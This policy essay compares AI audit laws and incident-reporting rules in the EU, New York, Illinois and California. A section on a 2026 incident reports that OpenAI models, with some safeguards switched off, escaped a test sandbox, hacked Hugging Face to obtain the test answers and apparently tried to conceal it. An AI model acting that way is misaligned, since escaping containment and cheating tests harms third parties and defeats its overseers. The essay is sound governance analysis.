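The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems separate records from independent examination in much the same way. Providers of all such systems must keep documentation, but among the stand-alone systems in Annex III, the amendments on EUR-Lex currently provide for outside assessors before sale only for biometric ones. The company that makes the benefit software can prepare its documentation, assess itself and start selling before any independent examiner has read the documentation. National authorities can ask for the documents later, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can request them through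 those authorities.

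## Whether audits make organisations answer for their systems

Audits lead to accountability only if somebody can act on the findings. Otherwise, an organisation can give an independent auditor full access, receive a damaging report and carry on as before. New York City was one of the first governments to require audits of commercial AI. It enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

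### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool picks 60 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.67. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. The employer could publish the 0.67 ratio and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although a rejected woman might cite the figure in a discrimination case.

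The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. With 200 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 500 times if men and women were equally likely to be picked. If 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men were picked, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce the gap about one time in three.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If other employers ran it on 1,800 women and 1,800 men and it picked 45% of each, adding the first employer's candidates would bring the totals to 870 of 2,000 women and 900 of 2,000 men. The pooled ratio would be 0.97, and a reader of the summary would not see that the first employer's ratio was 0.67.

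The city left many other choices to auditors. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they can exclude some historical data, such as particular years, as long as they disclose it. They also decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits conducted under the law and built software to automate the required tests. They found problems with the reliability of the data, the demographic groups covered and the impact ratio itself. Their firm, Eticas.ai, sells such tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the tests' weaknesses.

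### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates.

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the other 373 hadn't necessarily broken the law. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software, may have concluded that its recruiters always make the final decision, or may be ignoring the law. Applicants can't tell which of these is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with a poor impact ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool.

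Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors, for *Auditing Work*. Auditors said it was very hard to get data from employers and from the vendors who built the tools. They also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. They also thought lawmakers had been wrong to expect that publishing results would stop employers from using biased tools. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the small number of posted audits is consistent with what the paper says about the narrowed definition.

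Enforcement didn't make up for this. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In December 2025 the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). Among 32 companies, the department had found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones (RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).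 The department therefore had much the same difficulty as the students, even though it had the power to ask questions.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. New York let employers decide whether they were covered, set no pass mark and rarely checked. Its experience therefore doesn't show that audits of hiring tools can't work, and is better evidence about weak audit laws than about what happens after a thorough audit.

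### Tests that companies couldn't ignore

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three commercial products that inferred a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the tests in *Actionable Auditing* after the companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM, and from 34.5% to 4.1% for Megvii's Face++.

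Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the original researchers had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that public criticism made a difference. However, nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so it isn't clear how much they had improved on their own. The three named companies could also have tuned their products to a set of photographs they knew about.

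The auditors had no contract with the companies, no legal power and no access beyond sending in photographs. But they chose the test, named the products and could publish whatever they found. They could only put pressure on companies that cared about the publicity. A welfare office has less to fear from bad publicity because its claimants can't go elsewhere. The improvements also concerned accuracy, which leaves open whether the police should be using the products.

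### Who chose the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial involving 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

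- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

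Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the difference in pollution is much better evidence than a comparison of companies that volunteer for audits with companies that don't. But the changes were all made together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from changing how auditors were chosen, paid or checked. The regulator could also order a plant to close, and accurate reports might have had less effect if nobody had been able to punish the plants they exposed.

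The parallel with AI depends on having something to measure. Particulates have a legal limit and an engineer can sample the same chimney twice, but auditors of frontier models still lack agreed criteria. The welfare office's software is more like the chimney, because a second auditor could run the first auditor's test claims through the same version and check whether the first reported the results correctly.

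### Audits and the people who use them

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compares audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It finds that only some led to any accountability, and argues that this depends on an audit's design, its methods and the institutions around it. Academic auditors often do no more than evaluate a model or dataset. Journalists and campaigners are more likely to start with people who have been harmed and to press somebody for a response. Because the paper compares existing cases, its findings could partly reflect journalists' tendency to pick stories in which the harm is already serious.

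DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Journalists reported in 2023 that the agency had mostly accused students with a migration background. An investigation then found indirect discrimination, and in 2024 the government apologised and set aside €61 million for the students affected. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of that algorithm, partly to add to public knowledge of good practice, since auditors don't always have to disclose their reports. The journalists had made the issue hard to ignore, and the minister responsible had to answer to parliament. An equally good audit might not have led to an apology if it had stayed in the agency's files.

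### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks from the algorithms that recommend content.

The platform picks and pays the auditor, as in the old Gujarat system, but the Act limits the relationship. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. For a year before and after the audit, the auditor can't sell the platform other services on the same matters. The platform has to give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions.

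The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to say how it will carry them out or to justify doing something else. The platform sends the complete reports to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months, with confidential passages removed if necessary. The platform therefore has to explain itself to a body that can question it and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense.

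It is less clear whether the audits themselves cause the Commission to act. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But it had opened the case in December 2023, before the first yearly audits were complete, so this is not an example of an audit leading to a fine. The fine does show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, which may make companies take a negative audit opinion more seriously.

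### What Illinois will require from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). California and New York already had similar laws on the safety of frontier models, but those laws did not require audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to have a third-party audit every year from 1 January 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Catastrophic here means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage,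 in a single incident.

The company hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make the permitted redactions. The European rule is stronger because it gives the Commission the complete version.

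The auditor mainly checks whether the company follows the Act and its own framework. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk, so a company that promises little could get a clean report more easily than one that promises a lot.

A bad report doesn't trigger a penalty or oblige the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a company that doesn't comply with its own framework breaches the Act, and the attorney general could use the report as evidence in court. Members of the public can't sue under the Act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that skips its first audit therefore risks a fine of up to $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a fairly deep audit of a frontier developer costs $1 million or more, so the fine alone isn't much of a deterrent to skipping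 the audit for a company that expects a damaging report, though the publicity might be.

### California's register and Virginia's study

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one. The governor signed both in the same week, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill lets these auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They must report each year on their methods and on funding changes that bear on their independence, but not on what they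 found at particular companies. The bill doesn't give them a right of access. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. The auditor's report goes to the audited company. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

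Lawmakers weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes for a job offer could wait until the audit is finished, which the 12-month ban would have made less attractive.

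The two laws will matter more if California later makes audits compulsory. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Virginia's HB 797 instructed a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Virginia does not yet have rules on who pays an auditor, what the auditor can see or what happens after a bad report.

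### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed going further with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would license verification organisations, according to DLA Piper. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's provisions on frontier models closely follow the state laws, and that the draft's future was uncertain partly because of disputes over whether federal law should override those laws.

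The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, proposes two kinds of examination. Large developers would have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess them continually and report at least every six months.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
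|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Nobody under these laws | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who picks and pays | The developer | The company may pay, at market rates | The developer | The developer picks a licensed verifier; regulations would cover funding and conflicts of interest |
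| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No right of access in SB 813 | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems, on request |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Auditors' details and the state's criteria | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report; the full report goes to the Commerce Department |
| After a bad finding | The attorney general can sue if the findings reveal a breach | Possible evidence in court | Penalties of up to $1 million a day if the findings reveal a breach | A written response within 14 days, and possibly an emergency order |
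| Start | January 2028 | Criteria by January 2028, register by January 2029 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first suitable licence |

The licensed verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own framework. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company therefore could not pass by promising little, but the verifier would have to compare, for example, faster medical research with a small chance of a biological attack, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

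A bad finding would also have more definite consequences. The verifier would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't hold it back. The company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model or its use. For less urgent problems, the company would have to respond to the recommendations, but the bill wouldn't require it to follow them, although regulations could add that requirement.

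None of these American measures has someone other than the audited company assign the auditor, as the Gujarat trial did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which is similar to the trial's repeat measurements. It could also revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step, but thinks oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

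### False assurance

Critics worry that a poor audit can be worse than none, because people may stop asking questions once a system has passed. Suppose, for example, that 40 of every 100 systems have a serious fault. A careful auditor passes 57 of the 60 sound systems and 8 of the 40 faulty ones, so about 12% of the systems that pass are faulty (8 of 65). A lenient auditor passes the same 57 sound systems and 36 of the faulty ones, so about 39% of the systems that pass are faulty (36 of 93), barely below the 40% before the audit. Someone who mistakes the lenient auditor's certificate for the careful one's will think a serious fault is about a third as likely as it really is.

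Gujarat's old system could mislead a regulator, since one that believed the reports would have thought that 93% of plants met the particulate limit. New York's impact ratio can also mislead. A job applicant who reads that an independent auditor tested the software may assume the auditor approved it, when the law only required the auditor to calculate some ratios.

For frontier models the problem could be worse, because even a careful auditor may not have reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that third-party audits and several other main requirements in a policy blueprint from OpenAI depend on methods that "do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more hopeful that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider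 range of expertise, but it also says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a register of auditors without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. This argument obviously suits businesses that would rather not be audited, but it could still be right.

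Supporters of audits can answer that without an outside audit, people mostly rely on what the company says about itself, and a company is at least as likely to be lenient with itself as an auditor it pays would be. Some audits can also be useful before anyone agrees on how to measure catastrophic risk. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or whether a manager overruled the safety team, without being able to predict what a model will do. This is a good reply for audits of a company's conduct and records, but much less convincing for a certificate that says a model is safe.

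The danger also depends on how much legal protection a company gets from a favourable report. California's rule that an audit can count as evidence without settling a lawsuit seems sensible, because an injured person can still show that the auditor missed something. A law that protected every audited company from lawsuits would give companies a strong reason to hire lenient auditors.

Supporters often point to financial auditing as proof that private auditors can stay honest. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. That collapse gave other auditors a strong reason to be careful, but Enron's investors had already relied on the accounts the firm approved.

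The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The person suing would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules couldn't be found to have committed wilful misconduct. There is a practical case for immunity, because few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the main penalty for a careless verifier would then be losing its licence, which would happen only if the Commerce Department were willing to revoke a licence it had granted.

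## Reporting harm: incident reports, flaw reports and whistleblowers

A yearly audit can't catch a failure that begins after the auditor leaves, so regulators also depend on people to report problems. Reports can come from the organisation behind the system, from outsiders who find a flaw, or from employees. In the housing benefit case, the software company might notify an authority about the faulty income rule. An advice charity might report that the office had refused forty of its clients after a back payment. An engineer who had read the January test report might take it to a regulator.

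The company has the best information and the most to lose by sharing it. The charity risks little but knows only about its own clients' cases, and the engineer has the evidence but could lose their job for disclosing it.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that the Act leaves many of these terms vague.

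It is unclear whether 1,000 wrongly refused housing benefit claims would qualify as a serious incident. If the errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, they would probably breach laws that protect fundamental rights. If the software miscounted back payments for everyone, the provider could argue that the errors breached only benefits law. If a claimant lost her home and fell seriously ill as a result, the error might qualify because it "indirectly" caused her illness, but the provider would have to find out about her first.

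The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may first submit an incomplete report. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority.

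The European Commission published draft guidance with examples and a report template, and took comments until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, when Article 73 was due to start (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those have been postponed, so the benefit software's provider is unlikely to have anything to report under it before December 2027.

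Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as models "with systemic risk", already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them as 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

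The updates matter because the first explanation is often wrong. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw its most serious incident of 2026 mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that, to solve hard tasks, its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers did not want. A single report filed in the first week would have recorded only the earlier explanation.

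### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York will begin enforcing its RAISE Act in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315, which also requires audits, takes effect the same month (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). All three make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same four ways:

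- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

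The report can be very short. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires it to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four things.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
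|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | December 2027 for stand-alone systems | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Harm needed | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar, but a serious cybersecurity breach also counts | Death, injury or catastrophe, except for some cases of deception by a model | Same as California | Same as California |
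| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California | Same as California |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
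| Publicity | No duty to publish each report | No duty to publish each report | Reports confidential; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Reports confidential; anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | Reports confidential; anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 |

The usual reporting deadlines are much shorter in New York and Illinois than in California, but they don't apply to incidents that fall outside the definition. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. New York also cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the law took effect.

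### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The broadcaster KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had switched off some of their safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

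OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell any American state. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the break-in with the four definitions. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the definition about deception could still apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the models had arguably deceived their developer, although public accounts didn't show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing was arguably met too, because the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy.

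California's officials took the same view. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The laws of New York and Illinois weren't yet in force. If OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, neither had to publish the report. The code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in better than anything in the American laws, but it's less clear how the European duty applies to a model the company had not released.

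The state reached its view before OpenAI's outside evaluators published their review, in late August, describing attempts at concealment. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a bigger danger, until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. They would keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

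In a statement to Mission Local, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold by saying that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. The concern is reasonable, since an agency that receives hundreds of trivial notices may overlook an important one. But a developer could send a date and a short statement with very little effort, and an agency could sort brief reports by severity. A test environment's failure to contain a hacking model is also not a trivial incident.

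Lawmakers have considered wider definitions. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It might have, but the incident would also have had to increase the risk of critical harm "demonstrably", which OpenAI could have disputed. New York's original RAISE Act included the critical failure of technical controls, according to National Law Review, before the state adopted California's definition. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would drop the requirement that a loss of control cause injury, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

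In August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law that would require companies to monitor new models for incidents such as break-ins during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and quotes an executive who thought smaller competitors might struggle to afford the new safeguards. The request could serve OpenAI's interests and still be a good idea. Companies can only report incidents they have noticed, and a monitoring duty would help them notice more, which reporting rules can't do.

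### How many reports exist

No one outside the state government can count the reports filed under SB 53, because California exempts them from its public records law. The first anonymised summary is due from January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A low number of reports wouldn't show whether companies were complying, since it could mean that they had few critical incidents or that they failed to report them.

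Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This may help a rival fix the same weakness. It doesn't hold a company accountable, since competitors have no authority to judge it, and outsiders know little about how the companies use the agreement.

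Other industries have had mandatory reporting for decades, and their experience suggests that the official numbers will be far too low. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Manufacturers had been required to report since 1984, but hospitals had not, so manufacturers didn't learn of many problems. The housing benefit case has the same weakness, because under Article 73 the software company has the main duty to report, but claimants complain to the welfare office.

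Under-reporting also makes comparisons between developers misleading. If one developer has 10 incidents and reports 9, while another has 50 and reports 5, the first will look almost twice as dangerous in the official figures, even though it is safer and more honest. An agency that punished companies according to the number of reports would encourage them to report less.

### Confidential names and confidential facts

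Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by protecting people who report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports instead. NASA's staff remove identifying details, send alerts about hazards and put the reports in a public database. If pilots break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days, the FAA usually won't penalise them. The protection doesn't cover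 crimes or accidents. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, but warns that they can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

Keeping the facts confidential as well can hide safety problems, as it did with medical devices. For years the FDA let some manufacturers report known problems to a separate database that doctors couldn't see. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News found that, for 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA closed the programme and released its data that year.

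NASA publishes what happened without identifying who made the mistake, while the FDA's old programme kept that information from the people who most needed it. The American AI laws are closer to the FDA's programme, because they keep individual reports confidential and provide only for a yearly summary. A company that ran the same kind of hacking test as OpenAI might wait a year for a warning, and might not be able to work out from an aggregate figure which precaution had failed. The states can pass reports to other public bodies in the meantime, but they don't have to.

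NASA's approach would be harder to copy for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that readers could easily guess which company was behind a report of agents escaping from a hacking test. Some details, such as an unpatched software flaw, would also help attackers. An agency could still warn other developers about the failed precaution straight away and publish a fuller account once they had fixed it.

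### Reports from outsiders

Volunteers and researchers have built public records of AI failures independently of companies. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases that people submit, mostly from news articles, and editors group the articles about each event. Developers can use its records to learn how similar systems have failed. But a case usually has to interest a journalist to be included, and English-language coverage of well-known companies is the easiest to find. The database is therefore more likely to include a chatbot insulting a celebrity than claims quietly refused under an income rule in one city.

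Stanford University's AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, about 56% more than in 2023. The increase could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it or that reporters wrote about it more often. The count is a poor measure of risk, though the individual cases may still be very useful.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to make records from different countries comparable. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, include the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system involved. The Commission wants its own approach under Article 73 to align with the framework. A shared form could help researchers notice that the same product had failed in, say, Spain and Canada, but the framework doesn't require anyone to file reports or make anyone responsible for handling them.

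Outsiders can also look for flaws before these cause harm, at some risk to themselves. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot reveals personal data may break the company's terms of use, lose access to the account and face a legal threat. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes, largely borrowed from software security:

- Researchers would report flaws on a standard form that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the problem, and would follow agreed rules while testing.
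- Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect.

The shared system would be especially useful for AI because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. If a researcher reports the trick to only one company, its competitors' customers stay exposed.

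Legal protection would remove one reason for researchers to stay silent, but a company's promise of protection doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. The company also still decides whether to fix the flaw. In software security, researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish the details when it expires. That gives the company a reason to act even though it has no obligation to the researcher. Publishing is riskier when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, as can happen with AI models, because attackers learn about it and users gain little.

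The proposal also suits technical researchers better than the advice charity with forty refused clients. The charity can't query the welfare office's software or reproduce the fault, so it would need a regulator willing to treat a pattern of complaints as a reason to inspect the system. The American state laws allow members of the public to report critical safety incidents. In California, the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these reports, but the agency must review only those from developers and may ignore those from the public.

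### Employees who speak up

EU law protects people who report breaches of EU rules in many fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Workers can report to their employer or directly to an authority. The recipient must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally say within three months what it has done or plans to do. A worker who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action can go public and still be protected. If the employer later dismisses the worker, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

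In the United States, protection for AI workers depends more on the state. An Act of the Illinois General Assembly bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, these employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Other workers must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

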